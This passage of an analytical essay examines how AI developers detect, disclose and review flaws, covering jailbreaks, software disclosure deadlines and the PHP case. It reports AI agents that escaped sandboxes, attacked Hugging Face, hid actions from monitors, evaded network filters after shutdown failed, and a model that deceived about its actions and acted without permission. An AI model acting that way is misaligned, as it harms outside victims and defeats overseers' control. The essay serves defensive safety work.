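| 11 to 13 July | The agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them |

Detection was the slowest part of the response. OpenAI identified its agents nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended, then started containing them the same day. Containing them faster once they were identified would not have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI would have needed to notice the agents during the attack, preferably when the first one left the test environment.

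METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. When that many agents work at once, an attack can be over before a person reads the first alert. A developer that runs such tests therefore needs software that can cut off network access automatically, with staff checking afterwards whether the cutoff was necessary.

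The case also breaks an assumption in Householder and Spring's model, which is that the vendor learns of a problem as soon as the public does. OpenAI could read about the attack on 16 July but took another four days to connect it with its own agents. When agents can cause harm far from the company that runs them, the victim may announce an attack before the developer knows it has anything to fix.

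The delay was even longer for the access to an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026. The report reached the Australian government in September, at least 63 days later. Getting the information to the government was therefore the slowest stage, either because nobody had noticed the access or because those who had noticed didn't pass it on. Better monitoring would help in the first case, and a deadline for telling the affected organisation would help in the second.

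During those two months or more, the government couldn't use the report to check its records, warn patients or close the route into the portal. A developer protects future victims by containing its own system, but those already affected may have urgent work that they can't start until someone tells them.

### Hours, days or weeks

The right speed depends on what could happen while the team is still working. As a rough guide:

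| Time to first protection | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Hours | Someone is already using the flaw to cause serious harm; a dangerous universal jailbreak is public; an agent is acting against outside systems |
| Days | A dangerous flaw that only the finder and the developer seem to know about; a harmful tendency, such as flattery, that affects many users |
| Weeks | A minor jailbreak; a rare failure that does little damage |

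The first group needs a fast response because the attack has already begun or could begin at any moment. Attackers may steal more passwords every hour, and some of the damage may be permanent. In the other groups, the team usually has time to investigate before it responds.

A private universal jailbreak belongs in the second group because of the rediscovery figures. If m were 60 days, a team that wanted to keep the risk of rediscovery below 5% would have three days to respond. At the old software rate of 5.7% a year, it would have more than ten months. Nobody knows which figure is closer for jailbreaks, and the harm from a weapons jailbreak could be enormous, so it makes sense to plan for the shorter time. If the finder says she has told other people or found the jailbreak easily with a public tool, the team should respond within hours.

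Flattery needs a different calculation because there is no attacker to outpace. If a new version of a model seriously harms ten people a day, it will harm 70 people if the response takes a week and 20 if it takes two days. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o within a few days, which seems about right for a problem that was already harming people but took time to recognise.

These times are for the first protective measure. A lasting repair can take weeks, even for a flaw in the first group, and rushing it can do harm. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% failed to remove the vulnerability completely. The study didn't measure whether those fixes were rushed, but it shows that a team can't assume a released fix works. An incomplete repair may be worse than an announced delay, because customers who think they are safe will turn the dangerous feature back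 on.

A hurried fix can also help attackers if customers have to install it themselves. In tests, Claude Mythos Preview used public patches to write working attacks on web browsers within hours, according to Lbath and colleagues. So far, this hasn't made real attacks noticeably faster. For vulnerabilities that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of publication, the median time to listing has been between two and five days every year since 2022. But most customers take much longer than two days to install a patch. If people run an agent on their own computers, its developer should have the update ready for every supported version before publishing a fix for any of them. Bagnall also argues for coordinating fixes, even if AI has made secrecy less useful.

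Small, reversible measures, such as pausing one session, do little harm even if the suspicion behind them is wrong. But a team should have strong evidence of danger before it suspends a model for everyone.

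## When to publish and whom to warn first

After reporting a flaw, a finder still has to decide when to publish it. Setting a date in advance gives the vendor a reason to start work and limits how long users go unwarned. If the date arrives before there is a fix, publishing warns users but also informs attackers. But if the finder always waits for a fix, vendors have little reason to take her next deadline seriously.

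Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used software for vulnerabilities, popularized the 90-day deadline. According to Google Project Zero (2019), one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years, and another doubled the regularity of its security updates. The team chose these examples itself, and other things changed over those years, but the examples fit what Arora and colleagues found about publicity and patches. Project Zero lists deadline extensions in only 10 of 2,103 cases, including Spectre and Meltdown, two hardware flaws it kept private for 216 days.

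Users can learn that a flaw exists before anyone publishes the details. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would try this. About a week after reporting a flaw, the team would name the vendor, the product and the deadline, without describing the flaw. Customers could then ask the vendor how it was responding.

### Shorter deadlines for software flaws

From 2021, Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If a vendor met the deadline, the team waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users could install the patch. On 13 November 2026 the team dropped the extra 30 days, and it now publishes 90 days after the report whether or not a fix exists. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that this period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028.

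Three days later, Anthropic shortened its deadlines for vulnerabilities that its Claude models find in other people's software. For anything it reports from 1 January 2027, vendors will have 30 days to fix high-severity and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest, instead of 90 for both, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If nobody responds, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Its deadline for flaws already under attack remains seven days.

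The two policies treat patched flaws differently. Anthropic will wait 30 days after a patch appears before publishing full technical details, down from 45. Project Zero assumes that attackers can work out an exploit from the patch almost at once, so it sees little value in waiting, and thinks the delay may give users a false sense of secrecy. For a serious flaw, the details would normally come out on these days after the report:

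| Vendor releases a patch on | Project Zero's old rule | Project Zero from January 2028 | Anthropic from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Day 40 | Day 30 | Day 40 |
| Day 25 | Day 55 | Day 30 | Day 55 |
| Day 60 | Day 90 | Day 30 | Day 30 |

In the last row, attackers have the details for a month before users have a patch. Both organisations allow exceptions. Anthropic will agree a different timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and Project Zero may give hardware makers longer.

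They also disagree about severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* quotes the team's argument that severity affects a flaw's impact but not attackers' chance of finding it. This argument is largely sound, because if one flaw is ten times as damaging as another and equally easy to find, both keeping it secret and publishing it without a fix are ten times as dangerous. Severity alone is therefore a poor reason to choose a different date. But a vendor with few engineers has good reason to fix the worse flaw first, and Anthropic's extra 15 days for lesser flaws make that easier.

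OpenAI has taken a more relaxed approach to deadlines. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left the company's timelines open-ended by default, because OpenAI expected its models to find more complex bugs that would take longer to resolve. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (September 2025) does not commit the company to strict publication timelines. OpenAI usually publishes with the vendor's consent, but may publish without it if, for example, attackers are using the flaw or the vendor hasn't acted diligently. In October 2026 the company was still asking the maintainers of open-source programs how long disclosure windows should be, so it had probably not settled on a fixed deadline.

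### Whether maintainers can keep up

Short deadlines make sense if other people will soon find the same flaw. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, was the eleventh person in six weeks to report a flaw that let shoppers buy things for free. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that its bounty programme receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023.

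Project Zero's fixed date is also practical, because its staff can't keep negotiating with vendors over whether each vulnerability counts as fixed. They now find several a week in products where they once found a few a year.

The main objection is that maintainers can't work any faster. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that maintainers are "just going to burn out and give up". Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had fixed every bug her team sent them in 2026 in less than 30 days, except one that took 31.

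The 680 open-source projects on Anthropic's dashboard have a much larger backlog. When Anthropic announced the 30-day deadline, it was also giving maintainers 30 more days for serious bugs that had already passed the 90-day deadline. Project Zero's reports may be easier to handle because it sends fewer and chooses them carefully.

A simple rule about queues, known as Little's law, shows why the number of reports matters:

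W = L / λ

The average wait, in weeks, is the number of reports in the queue divided by the number that the project completes each week. A project with 20 open reports that completes two a week has an average wait of ten weeks. To reduce this to 30 days, it would have to complete between four and five a week or keep the queue below nine. A deadline may persuade a company to hire more engineers, but volunteers often have no money to hire anyone. They benefit more from reports that include a working patch, which Anthropic promises to supply where possible.

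Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change could also make them fix the bugs it reported ahead of more severe ones, or stop trying to meet the deadline. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys called the first concern fair, but said the alternative was to let attackers set the deadline.

His reply is strongest for flaws that attackers will actually use. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, says in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that 5 or 6% of flaws have historically been exploited, and he sees no sign of an increase. Publishing details of an unfixed flaw could therefore prompt attacks that would otherwise never have happened. But nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will exploit, and Daniel adds that they now need hours or days to do so instead of months. Project Zero's gradual schedule is a reasonable response to this uncertainty,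 since the team can see how vendors cope with 60 days before it moves to 30.

### OpenAI's five stages

A deadline helps decide when to publish, but a flaw in widely used software also raises the question of whom to tell before then. OpenAI proposed an answer in October 2026, which Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out in five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use powerful AI models to look for ways around the patch and for related flaws.
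2. Selected organisations get a head start. A hosting provider might test a temporary protection, for example, while a security company writes rules to block attacks.
3. The responders bring in governments.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, hosting providers and operators.
5. The maintainers release the patch. The responders publish guidance and keep helping people install it.

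Who gets early notice depends on whether the organisation protects others, how long it needs to act and whether it can handle sensitive information. Comparable organisations should face the same criteria, and the maintainers make the final decision. Each participant receives only the information its job requires. One may need a working exploit to test its defences, while another needs only a list of signs of an attack to look for in its logs.

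The responders would reconsider the timetable if attackers used the flaw, someone leaked it, a public patch revealed it, or stalled repairs increased the danger to users. OpenAI left some hard questions open, including how to fix versions that no longer receive security updates.

There is a simple way to think about early notice. Telling one more organisation is worthwhile if

B > p × L

where B is the harm that its preparation prevents, p is the added chance of a leak and L is the harm a leak would cause. Suppose a hosting company could protect 6 million websites one day sooner, while a leak would expose 60 million websites for three days. The benefit is 6 million website-days and the possible loss is 180 million, so telling the company is worthwhile if it adds less than a 3.3% chance of a leak. For a company with 60,000 websites, the limit would be 0.033%. This is a good argument for starting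 with organisations that protect many others.

### The PHP flaws

OpenAI drew its plan from the response to two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Together, the flaws could let an attacker take over a server. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, had known about the underlying problem since 2024 but hadn't found a way to exploit it or fix it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). At the foundation's request, the security company Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026 using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A Calif researcher found an exploitable flaw on 11 August. Another company, Wiz, independently found and reported both flaws.

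Richter (2026), in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the repair affected nearly 200 files and took more than 10,000 lines of code. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports a foundation team of one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. The team released the patch on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's discovery. A strict 30-day deadline would have made the details public on 10 September, almost six weeks before the patch.

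The long embargo was dangerous too. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, while the flaws were still supposed to be secret. Amazon couldn't tell how the attacker had learned of them. The responders should have told fewer people if someone with early notice leaked the information, or aimed to publish sooner if the attacker found the flaws independently.

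On 20 October a self-employed consultant posted about the flaws on Hacker News. He had no connection with the responders and later apologised. He says in Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* that his contact had told him there was no embargo, and that her own contact had told her the same. Someone in the chain passed on the warning without its conditions. Responders often use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show how widely people may share information. The labels have no legal force and don't help if someone leaves them off.

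The consultant wanted to help others prepare, but could have done so while revealing much less. Two months earlier, the PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) had advised maintainers to announce only that a security release was coming and when. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, the consultant's post also revealed the flaws' CVE numbers, what an attacker could do and how far back the affected versions went.

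The next day Chainguard, which supplies secured versions of open-source software, published its fix more than six hours early. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, apologised but argued that attackers were already using the flaw. Others disputed this, and Lorenc called the amount of proof needed to break an embargo a "grey area", according to *Culisele breșei din limbajul de programare PHP*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul about his interview with Politico. The PHP team had reserved the right to release early if attacks began or the details became public, so anyone who saw evidence of an attack could have taken it to the maintainers. It would help if future plans named a person who could approve an early release at any hour and stated what evidence would be enough.

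Commercial rivalry may have made matters worse. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* accuses people with privileged knowledge of racing to break the news, and says companies that do this treat early access as a marketing asset. Akamai sells security services and worked on the response, so it is criticising competitors. But the incentive is real, because the first company to confirm a leak gets the publicity while all users bear the risk.

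Publication led to many more attacks. Cloudflare's chief executive reported thousands of attempts across its network in the ten hours before the announcement and hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it. Few seem to have succeeded, partly because the exploit was hard to get working reliably.

Hosting providers also protected many sites that the official patch didn't cover. OVHcloud's *php2shell* explains that the company started watching for attacks when it heard that a release was coming. It then installed fixes for all 15 PHP versions it offers. Its own engineers had to write the fixes for eight of those versions because no official ones existed.

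### Which reasons apply to AI models

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) sets new deadlines that don't generally apply to flaws in Anthropic's own models, and it leaves reports from outside researchers to a separate policy. Anthropic may publish a serious flaw in a maintainer's software after 30 days even if there is no patch, but a participant in its private programme for weapons jailbreaks needs its consent to disclose a jailbreak that Anthropic has already fixed.

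Most of the timetable for software flaws is unnecessary when the flaw is on the developer's own servers. Users have no patch to install, so only the developer needs advance notice. Attackers may notice that an old prompt has stopped working, but they can't study the new classifier as they could a public patch. The developer can also act quickly, as OpenAI did when it fixed ChatGPT Agent within one business day. A deadline of a few weeks would usually leave enough time for the fix and some testing.

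The deadline is still useful because the developer could otherwise fix the flaw and tell nobody. OpenAI generally doesn't reserve CVE numbers for faults on its servers, so there may be no public record. A customer whose agent handed over her passwords before the repair might then not know to change them. Google has a partial solution. Its main bounty programme will automatically publish reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn at least $10,000, no sooner than 30 days after the fix. This informs the public about repaired flaws but puts no pressure on Google to make the repairs.

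The developer and the finder may also disagree about what counts as fixing a jailbreak. A classifier that blocks the original wording may miss altered versions, as in the experiment by Peng and colleagues. Project Zero avoids having to declare a flaw fixed or unfixed by publishing on a fixed date and describing how well users are protected. A finder could do the same with a jailbreak, but leave out the working prompt if altered versions still succeed.

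A jailbreak that works on several companies' models is more like the PHP case, because everyone affected needs time to act. There are fewer organisations to tell, but none has authority over the others. PHP's maintainers could approve one fix and set one release date, whereas each AI developer has to test and repair its own system. Waiting for all of them could let the slowest company delay publication indefinitely. A coordinator could set one date for everyone, give the companies the same information on the same day and move the date forward if attacks began.

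Disclosure is hardest to time for flaws in open-weight models, because a working jailbreak remains useful to attackers indefinitely. If the jailbreak is dangerous, it makes sense to warn the large hosting companies and keep the prompt private much longer. OVHcloud, a hosting company, played a similar role when it fixed old versions of PHP that the maintainers no longer supported. Prompt injection calls for earlier publication, because it puts the people running the model at risk, and they can limit an agent's tools without seeing the text that hijacks it.

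Announcing only that a jailbreak exists probably gives attackers little help, at least for a leading model. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested, so attackers already have reason to look for them. A public notice like Project Zero's, which names the developer and gives a deadline but doesn't describe the technique, would pressure the company with little risk of helping attackers.

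### How evaluators give notice

Organisations that specialise in testing AI models face these choices repeatedly, so it helps to agree on terms before testing starts. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy. Transluce wrote its policy to meet that requirement. It will agree to extend its usual 60-day limit only if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem.

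Sixty days is twice as long as Anthropic will give maintainers for serious bugs. It seems generous for a jailbreak of a hosted model, which a developer can often block within days, but more reasonable if the developer has to retrain the model or redesign its safeguards.

Transluce may also warn companies that host the affected model and other developers whose models could have the same flaw. It gives developers representative examples but may withhold some attack prompts. If a developer trained its classifier on every known prompt, the evaluators couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed the weakness or the classifier had only learned those prompts. With 100 prompts, they might share 70 and use the other 30 to test the fix.

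Transluce may publish without giving a developer advance notice if the developer has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives developers a reason to treat researchers well, but their users could suffer if Transluce published a dangerous flaw without notice. A developer that gives Transluce special access may impose a non-disclosure agreement that overrides the usual terms. The access may help evaluators find more flaws, but the agreement may leave them less free to warn anyone about them.

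### Warnings between AI developers

AI developers have recognised for some time that they need a way to warn each other. Anthropic's undated proposal *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* calls for a process through which developers can share information about significant risks and the measures that reduce them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can do this privately under their sharing agreement. The agreement can't protect everyone, because a jailbreak may also work on models from companies outside the Forum.

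In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security. It would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, including with hospitals and power companies that use AI systems. These organizations would need different information than AI developers would. A hospital, for example, needs to know which agent feature to turn off, while a developer needs the jailbreak itself to test its model.

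A developer should warn its competitors soon after it reproduces a jailbreak, without waiting to finish its own repair. Once the jailbreak stops working on one company's model, attackers will try another's. If the second company learns of the jailbreak only then, the first company's repair may have sent attackers to the second company's users.

The warning doesn't need to include much dangerous material, since a developer can start a repair from a single example. The sender could supply one prompt containing a harmless request, a short description of the technique and the conditions for sharing it. The recipient could then test its own model without receiving the harmful answers the first model gave.

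Competing companies have reasons not to warn each other about vulnerabilities. Finding a universal jailbreak can take expensive testing, and a company that shares one helps a competitor catch up. The recipient also risks losing customers if the sender uses what it knows to win them over. Even a warning to the authorities can have serious commercial effects. A report by Amazon researchers, for example, led to the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A neutral coordinator could reduce these problems by removing the sender's name and sending the warning to all affected companies at once. The companies could also agree not to use warnings in their marketing.

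Secrecy terms can also hinder disclosure. Anthropic at first required partners in Project Glasswing to keep their findings inside the programme. According to Quartz (2026), it changed the rules in May 2026 to let partners share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and others if they followed responsible disclosure standards. The private bounty programmes for weapons jailbreaks could make a similar change.

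## Scheduled and event-triggered reviews

A response team mostly works on reported flaws. Other flaws never reach it because nobody has found them or the finder kept quiet. Safeguards can also weaken without anyone attacking them. An engineer might loosen a classifier to reduce complaints from chemistry students, or a new version of a model might answer questions that the old one refused. At a review checkpoint, staff test the safeguards again and record a decision, even if no report has come in.

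### Dates and events

Some reviews happen on a fixed date, such as the first Monday of each quarter. They don't depend on anyone noticing a problem, and a busy manager can't easily cancel one by deciding that nothing important has changed. But the dates may not line up with the company's releases. If a developer finishes a quarterly review and releases a new model ten days later, a flaw in that model could go unexamined for the 81 days until the next review.

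Other reviews follow an event, such as a new model, a jump in what a model can do, a new tool connected to it, or an incident. For example, on 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately began requiring its new monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. It had previously required this monitoring only for training and evaluations in which such models used tools.

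An event-triggered review comes when new flaws are most likely, but it depends on someone recognising the event. OpenAI missed a chance for such a review in early July, about a week before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to reach the internet through an internal server and were sharing them on an improvised message board. By 4 July they had overloaded the server and caused an outage. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. Staff blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board. The company then resumed its cyber evaluations before it understood what the message board meant for containment.

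OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The staff had repaired the immediate fault, as response teams normally do. A written list of triggers might have led them to a wider review if it had included "an agent gains access that nobody gave it".

### What a good review does

A review should rerun old attacks on the current system, because a newer model can be worse than the one it replaces. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and tended to proceed with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI could see the decline because it had results for both versions.

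The number of attempts matters when staff compare two versions. Suppose 1 of 100 old attacks worked last quarter and 5 of 100 work now. That difference could easily be chance, but if the figures are 10 of 1,000 and 50 of 1,000, the safeguards have almost certainly weakened. A developer that reruns only a handful of famous jailbreaks will notice a large drop in protection but may miss a gradual one.

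The review should also check that earlier repairs still hold. During a collaboration in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded with product fixes, changes to policy enforcement and further classifier training. It then tested its improved monitoring against universal jailbreaks the institute had found. Such a repeat test is more informative if the testers have withheld some attacks, as Transluce does.

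Testing with old attacks shows little about how a system will handle new techniques, so reviewers need to invent some. Anthropic has tried to automate this work. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers that ran from April to September. Anthropic did the comparison itself. If the result is right, the company can search broadly for new jailbreaks whenever it wants, without first recruiting hundreds of people.

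A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation of its assessment that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A review can therefore produce a reassuring result that doesn't hold in ordinary use. Reviewers can reduce the problem by including samples of real conversations and making their tests more like those conversations.

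Each review has to end with someone making a decision. The record should state which version the reviewers tested, which attacks worked, what the company will change and who approved the result. It should also name the person who may stop deployment. It is best to agree before the test what result would lead that person to stop it, because otherwise staff who want to release the model can argue afterwards that a bad score doesn't justify stopping.

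### The arithmetic of review intervals

Suppose flaws arise evenly over time, reviews take place every T days and each review finds every flaw present. A flaw that arises u days after a review waits T − u days for the next one. The mean wait is

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (T − u) du = T/2

With four reviews a year, T is about 91 days and the mean wait is about 46.

Now suppose that monitoring catches a share c of flaws as soon as they arise. Those flaws wait no time at all, so the mean over all flaws becomes

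(1 − c) × T/2

If monitoring catches 80%, the mean falls to about 9 days.

| Arrangement | Mean wait |
|---|---|
| Four reviews a year | 46 days |
| Eight reviews a year | 23 days |
| Four reviews a year, with monitoring that catches 80% at once | 9 days |
| One review a year, with the same monitoring | 37 days |

Doubling the number of reviews halves the mean time a flaw goes undetected, so adding monitoring reduces it further than doubling reviews does if monitoring catches more than half of all flaws immediately. The developer would need 20 reviews a year to reduce the mean to 9 days with reviews alone.

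This is a strong argument for monitoring, but the mean doesn't show that flaws missed by monitoring still wait 46 days on average and up to 91. These could also be the most dangerous flaws, since a careful attacker tries to avoid setting off alarms. Monitoring also costs money. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system for frontier models adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors. A monitor can also break without anyone noticing, so reviewers should test it too.

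Real reviews don't find every flaw. If each one finds a given flaw with probability d, the flaw waits for the first review and then, on average, for (1 − d)/d more. The mean wait without monitoring is therefore

T/2 + T(1 − d)/d = T(1/d − 1/2)

At four reviews a year and d = 0.8, this is 68 days. If the developer doubles the number of reviews but rushing them reduces d to 0.5, it is still 68 days.

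Anthropic faced this trade-off. Its original policy required thorough testing after every three months of improvements to a model. In 2024 the company admitted that one round had finished three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and taking the best. Anthropic (2026) says it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The longer interval also suited the company, which published no measurements of how many problems each schedule caught. But if the shorter schedule did make the tests worse, lengthening it may have done little harm.

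The formula still overstates the chance that an unchanging review will find a flaw, because it assumes that each repetition has a fresh chance of finding it. If the reviewers missed the flaw because none of their tests covers it, they will miss it again next quarter.

### What developers and governments have promised

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties its safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. The company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given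 context.

The EU code of practice asks developers to write a safety report on each covered model and keep it up to date. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes how OpenAI has promised to do this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives more detail on dates and procedures than the other company documents.

| Commitment | Interval | Event that triggers a review | Reviewer | Consequence |
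|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | A Risk Report every three to six months | Public release of a significantly more capable model, or a finding that an internal model is significantly riskier | Anthropic's experts, then its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The two officers decide whether development and deployment plans are acceptable |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No fixed interval for each model | A model reaches a High or Critical level of capability | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, with oversight by a board committee | The model needs stronger safeguards before it goes further |
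| OpenAI's safety-case proposal | None | A frontier training run is about to continue | OpenAI, under a framework it is still writing | The run waits for the documentation |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Repeated tests, more often if progress speeds up | A test result crosses an alert threshold | A governance body inside the company | No general release of a model at a critical level until that body accepts the safety case |
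| EU code of practice | At least every six months for the most capable models | Further training changes what a model can do, or a new integration increases the risk | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office | The European Commission can fine companies that break the underlying law |

Google DeepMind takes the time between tests into account when it sets alert thresholds. It sets each threshold far enough below the dangerous level that a test should trigger the alert before a model reaches that level. This is a sensible way to choose an interval, provided that capabilities don't jump further between tests than the company expected.

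Anthropic's policy has a gap in vulnerability response, because the failure of a safeguard does not trigger an extra analysis. The two events that do trigger one both concern a more capable or riskier model. Anthropic promises to disclose noteworthy changes to its safeguards, but generally in the next Risk Report. Each report describes the company's position on a date up to 30 days before publication. If a safeguard weakened the day after that date, and the next report appeared six months after the last one, the public might not hear about it for seven months, though staff could notice and repair it much sooner.

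The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model that has passed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions would prevent outsiders from judging the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive more than a month after the chief executive approves the plans. Anthropic says it wants to move this review earlier.

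In practice, Anthropic now goes further than this. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced in October that a team from METR was receiving access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. METR had already reviewed several Risk Reports. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology of one report but agreed that the risk was low. This kind of disagreement is useful because it gives Anthropic something specific to improve before the next report.

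OpenAI's arrangements changed during the autumn. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that a model needs one safety review before employees can use it outside research and another before its public release. The company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so the group may not see every case. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the narrower September proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

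The EU code gives developers less freedom to decide when a review is due, because it sets a maximum interval and covers changes made after release. For example, connecting an existing chatbot to email could require a new assessment even if the model itself hasn't changed. But the code is less complete in how it covers models that only employees use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies, applies to its public models, but to internal ones only in some cases involving the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

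Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. These are better suited to checking whether a company carried out its own reviews and acted on the results than to finding new jailbreaks quickly. Without monitoring between audits, a new jailbreak would go undetected for an average of six months.

### The pauses of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work for an unscheduled review of whether it was safe to continue. OpenAI says meeting its new security standards required substantial engineering and delayed its research.

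After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then examined each workload before letting it resume. On 18 August, with some workloads still paused pending stronger isolation, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During that pause, it strengthened and attacked its own research environments and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it looked to smaller runs for more evidence that the model would behave as intended.

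Checking the workloads one at a time was a good decision, because a single pass or fail for the whole company would have kept harmless work waiting or pushed managers to approve everything together. However, OpenAI both set the conditions and judged whether it had met them.

The August announcement included a rule for emergencies. If monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

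A month later, on 20 September, an OpenAI research model got around network filters and contacted a public chatbot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff took about five times as long as allowed. A shutdown drill might have revealed both the faulty automatic shutdown and the slow manual response beforehand.

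OpenAI then paused training, evaluations and the use of tools by its most capable models. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had added safeguards and improved alignment, which is hard for an outsider to check. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices that offer more definite conditions. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want developers to confirm that monitoring, logging, network restrictions and shutdown controls work, and senior leaders to be satisfied with the risk, before an agent is restarted. A developer can record a pass or a fail for each control, and an auditor can repeat the test.

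OpenAI's September pause in frontier model training lasted 11 days. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved training into offline environments and used its strongest models to attack them. The attacks succeeded in several ways. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of agents that escaped their sandboxes (restricted environments meant to contain them), moved between systems and reached the live internet. The agents exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its services.

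OpenAI repaired these weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October. It concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that is difficult to exploit, or an easy one that sets off an alarm. An alarm is useful only if someone can then stop the run, and that step had failed on 20 September.

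The public learned about the restart three weeks after it happened. By then, a separate review had found other problems. On 22 October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes. Finding the problem was the hard part, and it would make sense for the same reviewers to attack the repaired system too, preferably before OpenAI relied on it for another large training run.

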